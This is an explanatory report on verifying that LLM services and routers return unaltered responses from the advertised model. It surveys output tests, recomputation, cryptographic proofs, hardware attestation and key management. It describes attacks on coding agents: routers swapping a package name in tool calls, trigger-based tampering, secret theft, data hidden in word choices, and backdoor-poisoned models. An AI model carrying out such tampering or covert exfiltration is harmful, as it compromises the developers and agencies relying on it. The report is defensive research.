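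The researchers tried every pairing of 16 models, with one as the advertised model and another as the substitute. For the four advertised models they studied in more detail, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit of these models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, so a customer could afford to run one every day.

These results apply to routers that replace the model for every request. A router that learned to recognise the five questions could pass the test by sending only those to the real model. Miao and colleagues found that a router serving the right model can still fail the test if it changes the system prompt or sampling settings.

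### Substitutions that the tests missed

Cai and colleagues studied subtler substitutions, such as serving a quantised version of the advertised model. The quantised version needs less memory, which can save the provider money, and it gives very similar answers.

The researchers trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing, although earlier work with the same kind of classifier had distinguished unrelated models about 98% of the time. Benchmark scores were no more useful, since Llama 3 70B answered 78.2% of MMLU's questions correctly in its original form and 77.8% in 8-bit form. Asking a model for its name doesn't help either, because the quantised version usually gives the same name.

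Model Equality Testing had some success with the larger models, but a provider could defeat it by sending only some requests to a quantised version. When that version answered 20% of the requests, the test did no better than chance. For a smaller model, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when the quantised version answered every request.

Some services also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. These contain much more information than the text. In theory, the same model should always give the same values, but Cai and colleagues got different values from different serving software and different Nvidia chips. They also compared several services with their own copies of two small models, with the models always choosing the most probable token. Across 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly.

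The first version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, from April 2025, considered tests on log probabilities the strongest software method. The abstract of the later version, presented at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, concludes that nondeterminism defeats these tests in production and that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable".

### A better test for partial substitution

That conclusion now looks somewhat too strong. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that often catches a service that replaces only one answer in ten.

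The tester runs the advertised model locally and scores each response from the service by how unlikely that model is to produce it. Honest services differ in their settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. These settings tend to raise or lower the scores of the whole batch, so the method first corrects for any shift shared by all the responses. It then counts the responses that still score more than three standard deviations above normal, and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

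The researchers tested 26 honest services offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, two models with public weights. The highest false alarm rate for any service was 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the test caught the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. With the same number of requests and short responses, an adapted version of Model Equality Testing caught none of the main substitutes. One audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took up to eight minutes on a GPU.

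The test can still fail. In one setting, it never caught the previous Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform, at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. When another supplier served the same older model, the test caught it 69% of the time with 200 requests. The tester also needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use this method to audit Claude or GPT-6.

All these tests rely on patterns across many answers. If a router changes `lodash` to `lodahs` in one response to one developer, the responses to the tester's own 200 requests may all be unaltered.

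### Rerunning responses on a trusted copy

Recomputation checks an actual response. Someone with a trusted copy of the model feeds in the prompt and the finished response, then checks that the model would have produced each token. This needs only one pass through the model, as does a zero-knowledge proof of a finished response. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the check takes about 1% of the time needed to generate the response.

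The saving would be smaller for a coding agent, which may send 100,000 tokens of code and receive a 50-token tool call. The checker has to process the same 100,000 tokens, which account for most of the original work unless the provider had stored the results from an earlier turn.

Because of rounding, the checker can't demand an exact match and has to decide how much difference to allow. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* compares the scores that models gave to every possible next token at three positions and adds up the differences.

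| Comparison | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Same model rerun with other batch sizes (largest difference) | 4.08 | 10.91 |
| After one step of fine-tuning (smallest difference) | 471 | 1,090 |
| 8-bit version (smallest difference) | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Different model in the same family (smallest difference) | 329,096 | 643,719 |

They recommend a threshold of 15 to 20, which separates the noise in honest reruns from every change they tried. The gap is wide, but the fine-tuned and 8-bit models had only about one to three billion parameters. The honest reruns varied the batch size but not the type of chip, so a checker using different hardware might need a looser threshold.

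The text of a response doesn't include these scores, so some methods have the provider record extra data as the model runs. TOPLOC, which Wang, Qu and colleagues describe, records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer once every 32 tokens. It compresses each record to 258 bytes, a thousandth of the original size. The checker later recalculates the values and tests whether they closely match the recorded ones.

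DiFR, another method from 2025, can work with the tokens alone. The provider and checker use the same random seed, so an honest rerun nearly always chooses the same tokens. When a token differs, the checker measures how close its trusted copy of the model came to choosing the provider's token. A near tie suggests rounding, while a token that the copy would hardly ever have chosen, as `lodahs` probably would be, suggests a fault or tampering.

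The client has to trust the checker, which also sees the prompt and the response. Wang, Qu and colleagues criticise TOPLOC for relying on a single trusted party. Their system randomly selects several checkers from a network of GPU owners, who put down deposits that they can lose for false reports. Only one of the selected checkers needs to be honest. This spreads the trust, but strangers still see the data, so a hospital could hardly use the system for patient records.

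*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* proposes a way to keep the prompt private. A trusted party first computes the model's scores for a few test tokens. The user hides these tokens in the prompt and encrypts it, and the provider runs the model on the encrypted data without knowing which tokens are the test. If the provider uses another model, the scores for the test tokens will be wrong.

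This works well against wholesale substitution but poorly against small changes. With three test tokens hidden among 100 ordinary ones, a provider that tampers with only one randomly chosen token passes about 97% of the time. Encrypted computation is also still slow, although the researchers report that a related version of their protocol runs about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge proof they compared it with.

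### Checking random paths through the computation

In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, published a protocol in which the client checks a small random part of the provider's computation. It works as follows:

1. Someone trustworthy publishes a commitment to the model's weights after training.
2. The provider runs the model and records its trace, the list of all the intermediate values. It sends the client the output and a commitment to the trace.
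3. The client replies with a random value, which selects a path through the network from one output value back to the input.
4. The provider reveals the weights and intermediate values needed to check that path, and shows that they match the two commitments.
5. At each step on the path, the client recalculates one value from the values that feed into it.

Both commitments use a Merkle tree, which hashes values in groups and then hashes those hashes in groups until one hash is left. The provider can later reveal any single value and show it was in the tree without sending all the others.

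The checks run from output to input because the researchers found that checking isolated values didn't work well. Similar models often compute nearly the same values in their early layers, so a random check there would usually pass even if the final output was wrong.

The researchers timed the protocol on Llama-2-7B, using a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 3090. They ran zkLLM on the same machine but took its proof size from the zkLLM paper.

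| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's time for the proof | 5.8 ms to commit, plus about 0.007 ms per opening | 388.3 s |
| Client's time to verify | 12.44 ms | 2.36 s |
| Proof size | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |

Checking only a random path is fast but greatly weakens soundness, because nearly all of the calculation goes unchecked. The researchers therefore aim for a weaker property, "other-model soundness", which means the client can detect a provider that ran a substantially different model and submitted that model's trace.

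Their experiments support this. The chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B have very similar weights, but the paths the researchers sampled through the two models differed measurably. They then tried to forge a trace by adjusting the intermediate values until the output looked right. In about 3.5 million path checks, no forgery came close to passing. They warn that these results cover only the attacks they tried.

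A provider that makes one small change is much harder to catch. If it alters a single value in a layer of N values, one random path finds the change with probability at most 1/N. To choose each next token, Llama 2's final layer produces 32,000 scores, one for every token in its vocabulary. The provider could run the correct model and raise only the score of the token that turns `lodash` into `lodahs`. One path would catch this with probability at most 1/32,000, and a 50% chance of catching it would require checking about 22,000 paths. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that full soundness for language models remains an open problem.

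As with Sable, every proof reveals some of the weights, so a provider that wants to keep its weights secret would have to add a zero-knowledge layer, which would take more time.

### How many responses to check

A client can also save money by checking only some responses. Suppose the client checks each response with probability p, and the provider or a router has altered k of them. A given altered response escapes with probability 1 − p, and all k escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

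```
1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
```

| Share of responses checked | 1 altered | 10 altered | 100 altered | 500 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

This assumes that nobody can predict which responses the client will check and that a check always detects an altered response. If a check detects an alteration only with probability d, then p × d replaces p. With a 1% sample and one random path per response, the chance of catching the edited `lodahs` score is at most about one in 3.2 million.

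Sampling works well against cheating for profit because that kind of cheating has to happen often. A provider that saves a cent by using a cheaper model must do so millions of times to make real money. Let s be the saving per response and F the penalty for each substitution that the client catches. If the provider also loses the saving when caught, its expected gain per substitution is:

```
(1 − p)s − pF
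```

When p is 1%, cheating loses money if F is more than 99 times s. If s is one cent, a penalty of one dollar is enough, and a lost contract would cost the provider far more than that.

An attacker who wants to get the misspelled package `lodahs` onto one developer's laptop needs to alter only one response. If the client checks 1% of responses, it will miss the attack 99 times in 100, and the attacker's reward may be much greater than any penalty. Contract penalties also don't apply to an intruder who has broken into a router. To catch a single change with 99% probability, the client would have to check 99% of responses and finish each check before the agent acts.

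### Protected hardware that signs its output

Hardware attestation can cover every response. The provider loads the serving software into the chip's protected region. There the software hashes the model's weights and creates a new key pair, whose private key never leaves the region. The chip then signs a statement containing the hash of the software and the new public key, and the software signs each response together with the request.

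The client checks the chip's statement with the manufacturer's key, then uses the public key in the statement to verify the signature on the response. Unlike a provider's ordinary signature, this signature is evidence that particular software, running particular weights, produced the response.

Nvidia has built this protection into its Hopper and Blackwell chips. Cai and colleagues measured its overhead on one H100 running Llama 3 8B.

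| Measure | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

The last row matters most to a provider because busy servers process many requests together. A 3% loss is very small compared with the computation that zero-knowledge proofs require. But the measurement covers one small model on one chip, while the largest models run across many chips that have to exchange data securely.

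The client still needs to know what the hashes refer to, as with the commitment in a zero-knowledge proof. Cai and colleagues point out that this requires open-source serving software and a reliable way to publish the hashes of the weights. If the model is secret, the client would again depend on an auditor.

### A sealed router

Xie and colleagues tested this approach on the router with AEGIS, a design from June 2026. It puts only the code that handles plain text into a protected region. The rest of the router, which chooses accounts and bills customers, stays outside and has no access to the messages. The provider doesn't have to change anything, which is a big advantage over signed responses as long as the largest providers don't offer them.

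A small program on the developer's laptop checks the router's attestation before it sends the prompt. The encrypted connection then ends inside the protected region, where the code forwards every request and response unchanged. The code contains a fixed list of providers' addresses, so the operator can't redirect the messages to its own server.

The researchers tried four attacks: altering a command, swapping a package, doing either only after a trigger, and copying secrets. All four succeeded on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. The researchers wrote these tests themselves, and the result largely follows from the design, since an operator can't usefully edit text it can't read. The experiment mainly shows that the software works as designed.

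AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests. An ordinary router running the same forwarding code added 3.7 milliseconds, so the protection accounts for 2.0. A 4 MB request took an extra 183 milliseconds, which might matter for large images but hardly for text.

Unlike a signature at the end of a response, AEGIS stops the operator from reading the developer's source code and passwords. It also protects each piece of a streamed response as it arrives, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the end. But the developer gets no signed record to show an auditor later. The operator can also see the size and timing of the encrypted messages, and Xie and colleagues cite research that reconstructed text from this information.

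Someone also has to review the protected code, which is only 851 lines long. To test whether coding agents could do this, the researchers planted ten faults in the code. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. One of the two faults Codex missed would have let the operator change which model the request named. A company would probably want a human reviewer as well.

A dishonest operator has no reason to install AEGIS, so the protection depends on clients refusing to use routers without it. AEGIS also suits only routers that leave messages unchanged. A router that converts between providers' formats would need more code inside the protected region, which would make that code harder to audit. AEGIS relies on the provider being honest and gives no evidence about which model ran.

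### Physical attacks on attestation keys

In autumn 2025, university researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors. They placed an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and the researchers worked out the keys from these repetitions.

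An attacker with a stolen attestation key can run any software on an unprotected machine and sign a statement that the approved software is running. A client would accept the statement because the signature is genuine. TEE.fail showed that stolen keys could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's GPUs, which many language models run on.

These attacks require physical access to the machine, so a hacker on the internet can't carry them out. A provider with its own data centre could, and it is the party that a suspicious client most wants to check. The operator of an AEGIS router would normally have no way to attach a device, because the prototype runs on machines rented from Amazon. The client instead has to trust Amazon, which also supplies the attestation. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks from what AEGIS protects against.

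A zero-knowledge proof doesn't have this weakness, because the client can check it without trusting the machine that made it. Attestation is therefore the weaker check against a provider willing to physically open its own servers. But it gives much of the same protection against a remote intruder or a router operator on rented machines, with a small fraction of the computation.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Whom or what the client trusts | Cost | Readiness in December 2026 |
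|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output test | The service's answers resemble the named model's | Whoever supplies the reference answers | Cents per audit | Usable now; weak against partial substitution of closed models |
| Recomputation | The response fits the named model, within a tolerance | The checker, who usually sees the prompt and response | About 1% of generation time, more for long prompts | Research systems |
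| Random path | A small part of the computation fits the committed weights | Whoever published the commitment | Milliseconds of work and about 3.4 MB | Research prototype |
| Attested model server | Approved software produced the response, with approved weights if it checks them | The chip maker, the auditors and anyone who can touch the machine | 3% to 15% of throughput in one small test | Hardware on sale; needs published hashes |
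| Attested router | The router passed the provider's response on unchanged | The provider, the cloud company and the auditors | About 6 ms for a small request | Research prototype |
| Signed response | The key holder sent this response to this request | The provider | About 3 ms with sign-c | A few small services; none of the largest providers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced the part of the output that the proof covers | The verifier's code and whoever linked the commitment to the model | About 72 times the normal GPU time with FlashProve | Open-source prototypes |

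## Whether signatures and proofs detect tampering in high-security deployments

High-security deployments are those that plan for attackers much more capable than a dishonest router, such as an intelligence service that may spend a year inside a supplier's network to alter a few messages. They include systems in government, defence, critical infrastructure and the AI laboratories themselves. Many of them restrict or cut their network's connections to the internet and reach a model only through an accredited gateway, which is a router whose operator and configuration an authority has inspected. Accreditation makes a dishonest operator unlikely, but an intruder can still take over an honest operator's machines.

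The main experiments with signed responses and proofs took place under much easier conditions than a high-security deployment would face. Guan used a simulated provider on one computer, Luo and colleagues attacked their own router, and Anthropic tested FlashProve on an open-weight model. In the two signature experiments, nobody tried to steal the signing key or corrupt the client's software. Government agencies may have run unpublished tests. For now, the case for using either check in such deployments rests mostly on how the checks work and on what capable attackers have done to other signed systems.

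Morrison, in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, describes a demonstration from a regulated field. EQTYLab, the start-up where Morrison works, used protected Intel and Nvidia chips to produce certificates for MindEye 2, a brain-imaging model. The certificates let an outside auditor check the reported benchmark results without rerunning the work or seeing the data. Morrison puts the computing overhead at about 10%. But these certificates are a form of hardware attestation, and the demonstration involved no attacker.

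*AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that verifiable inference would protect AI developers against insiders and against tampering with deployed models. It cites Anthropic's public commitment to build a prototype that ties outputs to a specific set of weights. FlashProve appears to be that prototype.

### Where an attacker may sit

The table below assumes the best case for both checks. The client has pinned the provider's key and the commitment and waits for the result before acting. The signature covers the request and every tool call. The proof covers every token, and its verifier has no flaws of the kind found in other proof systems.

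| What the attacker controls | Does a signature detect it? | Does a proof detect it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Yes | Yes | The altered tool call matches neither the signature nor the output in the proof |
| Gateway that may redact text | Detects the edit, not its purpose | Detects the edit, not its purpose | Honest and malicious edits both change the text |
| Client library or verifier | No | No | The attacker controls the program that reports the result |
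| Provider's front end, before signing | No | Yes | The provider signs the altered response, but the model did not compute it |
| Signing key | No | Yes, if the commitment doesn't depend on the same key | The thief can sign anything but can't prove a false output |
| Inference server's token stream | No | Yes | The provider signs whatever tokens arrive, but the proof recalculates them |
| Weights, changed after the commitment | No | Yes | The new weights don't match the commitment |
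| Weights, compromised before the commitment | No | No | The commitment is to the compromised weights |
| Request, on its way to the provider | Yes | Yes | The client compares the request with its own copy |
| Hidden prompt, added at the provider | No | Yes, unless the proof allows hidden prompts | The provider can sign the original request, but the model read a different one |
| A copy of the traffic (passive reading) | No | No | The response is unchanged |

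A signature is enough to detect tampering by a router, and it takes milliseconds. Only a proof helps once an attacker has reached the provider. For example, an intruder might control the front-end servers, which turn the model's raw text into structured fields before signing. If the intruder changes `lodash` to `lodahs` on those servers, the signature will still be valid, but a complete proof will fail verification.

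FlashProve's default one-token check and Song's sampled proofs give much less protection than the table suggests, because both can miss edits this small.

An intruder on the inference server may want to send data out rather than alter a command. The intruder can hide stolen data in ordinary answers by choosing among several plausible next words, and the provider will still sign those answers. A proof that fixes the random seed, as Sable's does, removes that choice. FlashProve's optional check on whole replies is looser and leaves some choice.

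A stolen signing key does not help anyone forge a proof. But if the provider also signs its model commitments with that key, the thief can publish a commitment to a different model and then give a valid proof that the substitute model answered. A high-security client should therefore get the commitment separately, for example directly from the auditor who tested the weights.

Gateways that edit messages are a harder problem. A defence ministry's gateway might replace the names of military units in each prompt with code words, then put the names back into the response. Both checks would fail on the user's laptop, because the provider never saw the user's original prompt or sent the response the user received. AEX's receipts can show that the gateway made the change, but not that it changed only the names.

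The ministry could instead check the provider's signature at the gateway, which would then sign the edited response with its own key, but an intruder in the gateway could still alter anything. Letting the gateway edit only prose and requiring the provider's signature on every tool call would be safer. If a command needs a unit's real name, software on the laptop can fill it in after the check. The gateway would still need to account for its changes to the prompt, since AEX and sign-c both tie the response to the request.

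Neither check works if the attacker controls the program that performs it, because a corrupted verifier can always report success. Luo and colleagues exclude malicious agent software from the attacks they consider. The LiteLLM compromise shows how easily a trusted package can become malicious. A second verifier from different developers, running on another machine, would force the attacker to corrupt both.

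A compromised model can also pass every check. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns of backdoor poisoning, in which a model behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. Such a model might issue a tool call for `lodahs` only when the prompt mentions a particular agency. The provider could sign that call and prove that the committed model produced it.

Passive reading needs a different defence, such as the protected servers in Anthropic's confidential inference design. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was also testing private inference. But protected hardware is no guarantee. Miller reports that the three providers OpenRouter dropped after Moore's canary test were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, and that Phala runs models only on protected hardware. One company is too small a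 sample to judge the technology.

### SolarWinds: a valid signature on altered software

In 2020 the Texas company SolarWinds sent its customers software updates that contained a Russian intelligence service's code. The updates were for Orion, a network-monitoring program that US government agencies used widely. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how the attackers added a malicious file during the software's production, before the file was signed with SolarWinds' legitimate certificate.

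GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, dates the first break-in to as early as January 2019. The attackers inserted test code before they began inserting the malicious code in February 2020. Customers could download the altered updates from late March to early June. Once installed, the malicious file stayed inactive for about two weeks to avoid detection. It then collected information about the victim's systems and let the attackers decide whether to go further.

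Customers who checked the signature would have learned that the Orion update came from SolarWinds, but not that attackers had altered it. A signed response has the same weakness if an attacker alters it before it is signed. The damage could also be similar, because developers often give coding agents extensive privileges, as CISA notes administrators often did with Orion.

A proof of inference would reveal more than SolarWinds' signature did. It is like a check that a program was built from its published source code, which exposes anything added between the source and the finished program. But that check would miss malicious code in the source itself, just as a proof would miss weights compromised before the commitment.

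Tampering with model responses could be harder to discover than the SolarWinds attack. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an altered update, although the attackers compromised fewer than 100 of them. An official told GAO that the victims included nine federal agencies. A security company found the first evidence in November 2020, about eight months after the altered updates first went out. Other customers could then look for the same file on their own machines.

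An attacker at a model provider's front end could alter one response to one agency. No other customer would have a copy to examine, and the agency would have only the altered version with its valid signature. A zero-knowledge proof is especially useful here because the agency can check it without comparing copies.

### The stolen Microsoft key

An attacker who steals the signing key can produce valid signatures without breaking into the signing process. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes such a case at Microsoft. The board, a US government panel, links the attackers, a hacking group called Storm-0558, to China. The group broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

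Microsoft's email service recognises users by authentication tokens, which are signed messages that identify the logged-in user. Storm-0558 obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and the group used it to sign tokens for other people's accounts.

Two mistakes made the stolen key far more useful than it should have been. First, Microsoft failed to retire the key in March 2021 as planned, more than two years before the attack. The company replaced such keys by hand, but it stopped doing so altogether in 2021 after the process led to a major cloud outage, and it had no automatic alert for old keys. Second, the software that checked the tokens accepted the key for the accounts of companies and government agencies, even though the key was only for consumer accounts.

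Clients that check signed responses could make the same mistake by accepting every key a provider uses. A thief with the key for the provider's free chatbot could then sign tool calls that a ministry's client would accept. The client should accept only the key for the service the ministry uses, and only until a fixed expiry date.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. It noticed unusual access to its email on 15 June 2023, and an alert its staff had written flagged more the next day. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence. The board concluded that Microsoft could probably have detected or stopped the attack if it had looked for tokens that its own systems would not have generated.

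A model provider could look for forged signatures by recording a hash of every signature it makes and having clients regularly send it the hashes of the signatures they accepted. A hash missing from the record would point to a forgery. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so a million signatures a day would add only 32 MB to the record daily. This would expose someone who steals the signing key and signs responses on another machine, but not an intruder who uses the provider's own signing service.

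Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but by the end of the board's review it still did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. Such uncertainty would be very damaging for signed responses kept as evidence, because an auditor who doesn't know when a key was stolen can't tell which old responses the provider really signed, unless someone made a separate record at the time.

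In one respect, a stolen response key is less dangerous than Microsoft's key was. Storm-0558 could sign a token and log in to a mailbox over the internet, but someone who forges a response must also control a router or some other point on the path to deliver it to the client. On a direct connection, TLS would still block the forgery unless the provider uses the same key for TLS and signing, as *llm_sign* does.

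Key theft is a realistic threat in high-security deployments. The board notes that the industry links Storm-0558 to the 2011 theft of secret keys for SecurID, a log-in system with tens of millions of users.

### Before or after the tool call

The client, the program on the user's machine, can check a signature before it runs a tool call. In Luo and colleagues' tests, this check took a median of 0.59 milliseconds.

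Proofs take much longer than signatures, about 75 seconds per request with FlashProve, so the client could wait for them only on its riskiest actions. An agent that waited for proofs on two of its 50 tool calls would be delayed by about two and a half minutes, compared with more than an hour if it waited on all 50.

Risky actions are hard to identify in advance, however. In Luo and colleagues' Django example, the router made the website insecure by changing one line in an ordinary file edit. A rule that holds back only payments, deletions and software installations would have allowed that edit.

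A development team could avoid this problem by letting the agent finish its work and releasing the changes only after all the proofs had passed. The agent would work on a copy of the code, on a machine with no real passwords and no connection to outside networks. A delay of an hour might be acceptable, but current provers can't handle the long texts that coding agents use. A grid operator who needs an answer within seconds can't work this way and would have to rely on signatures and on limits to what the agent may do.

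A late proof can still reduce the damage from a slow attack. The SolarWinds file stayed dormant for about two weeks, and Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. If those attacks had come through altered model responses, a proof that failed within an hour would have given the victims time to react. It would not help against a package that steals passwords as soon as the agent installs it.

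The provider could also make proofs only when a client disputes a response. This takes far less computation than proving everything, but someone first has to become suspicious, and random checks would rarely find a single altered response.

Investigators also need the original data. GAO found that federal agencies had preserved data to varying degrees, which limited the evidence they could collect after the SolarWinds attack. Microsoft's logs normally went back only 30 days, so the 2023 intrusion may have begun earlier than its records show. A high-security client should therefore keep each request, nonce, response and signature for much longer than a month. These records contain sensitive prompts, so they need strong protection.

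### Keys and commitments on isolated networks

On a restricted network, where all traffic may have to pass through the gateway, the client software must come with the provider's key built in, as sign-c allows. The organisation should get that software from someone other than the gateway's operator and check the supplier's signature when installing it.

A built-in key is slower to replace. If the organisation updates its software every three months, a client may keep accepting a stolen key for up to three months after the provider withdraws it, so the organisation needs an emergency procedure for removing keys sooner. For planned changes, the provider can issue the new key well in advance and let both keys work for a while. Otherwise, clients that have missed an update will reject genuine responses, and staff may put off the next key change, as Microsoft did.

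Proofs also require regular deliveries to an isolated network. A client can check a FlashProve proof without contacting the provider, but it needs the provider's current 6.5 MB commitment. A large provider might have to replace this every two days, and someone would have to carry each new commitment into the network, along with an auditor's confirmation that it covers the same weights. This would be a considerable burden for a network that receives updates once a month.

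Some organisations run the model inside their own isolated network, which makes them the provider. They can sign responses with their own key to protect against tampering between the model's servers and the users. They can also check that the hash of the weight files matches the one the developer published. A zero-knowledge proof then adds protection mainly against an insider or intruder who controls the servers, which is the threat that concerns AI laboratories.

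### Refusing to act when a check fails

A client fails closed if it refuses to act on a response that it can't verify. This prevents a router from evading the check by removing the signature, but it also means that every fault in the signing system interrupts the service. If the provider's signing service is unavailable 0.1% of the time, clients lose almost nine hours of service a year.

A router can also force refusals by altering every response, but it could interrupt the service anyway by dropping the messages. Repeated false alarms are probably a greater danger, because staff may turn the check off. Microsoft showed how strong this pressure can be when it stopped replacing keys after an outage. This avoided further outages of that kind but left the 2016 key valid for Storm-0558 to use.

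Organisations can prepare for failed checks without letting the client run unsigned commands. They can arrange access to a second provider, with its own pinned key, over a separate route. They can also let staff read unverified text while the software still refuses unverified tool calls, although an altered sentence could mislead a person. A hospital or power station needs a procedure that works without the model, since any online service can fail.

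### What official guidance recommends

RAND's guide recommends signed data exchange between a model and its tools, but it does not describe a scheme for signing responses or mention proofs of inference. Its advice includes mutual TLS, audit logs, checksums of model weights, and dedicated services for storing keys and passwords. Much of this advice comes from companies that sell security products. The guide also suggests sending all clients through a single API gateway, which makes access easier to control and record but gives an intruder one place from which to alter every response. Clients behind such a gateway therefore have more need of the provider's signature.

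The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance has more official weight. Security agencies from seven other countries endorsed it, including the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It recommends hashes and digital signatures for training data, models and software. It warns that these methods can verify data only against its source and can't reveal changes made before publication, such as those that let the SolarWinds attack succeed. It does not mention signed responses or proofs of inference.

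The guidance also advises organisations to keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved. If each entry included a commitment, a client could use a proof to check that an approved version produced the response. The guidance recommends testing models regularly for changes in behaviour, which may reveal some backdoors that signatures and proofs can't detect.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendations for cloud companies apply equally well to model providers. The board wants these companies to include security logs in their basic service at no extra charge, and to disclose incidents even when no law requires it. Microsoft took six months to correct its mistaken explanation of how the key had probably leaked. Clients that rely on signed responses would need to hear about a stolen key within hours, because every forged response would pass their checks until they removed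 the key.

An organisation that buys access to a model can put such requirements in the contract. The Australian guidance already suggests contract terms on audit rights and continuity of service. A government department could add terms requiring signed tool calls, a deadline for reporting stolen keys, and proofs on request for disputed responses. It has far more bargaining power than a single developer.
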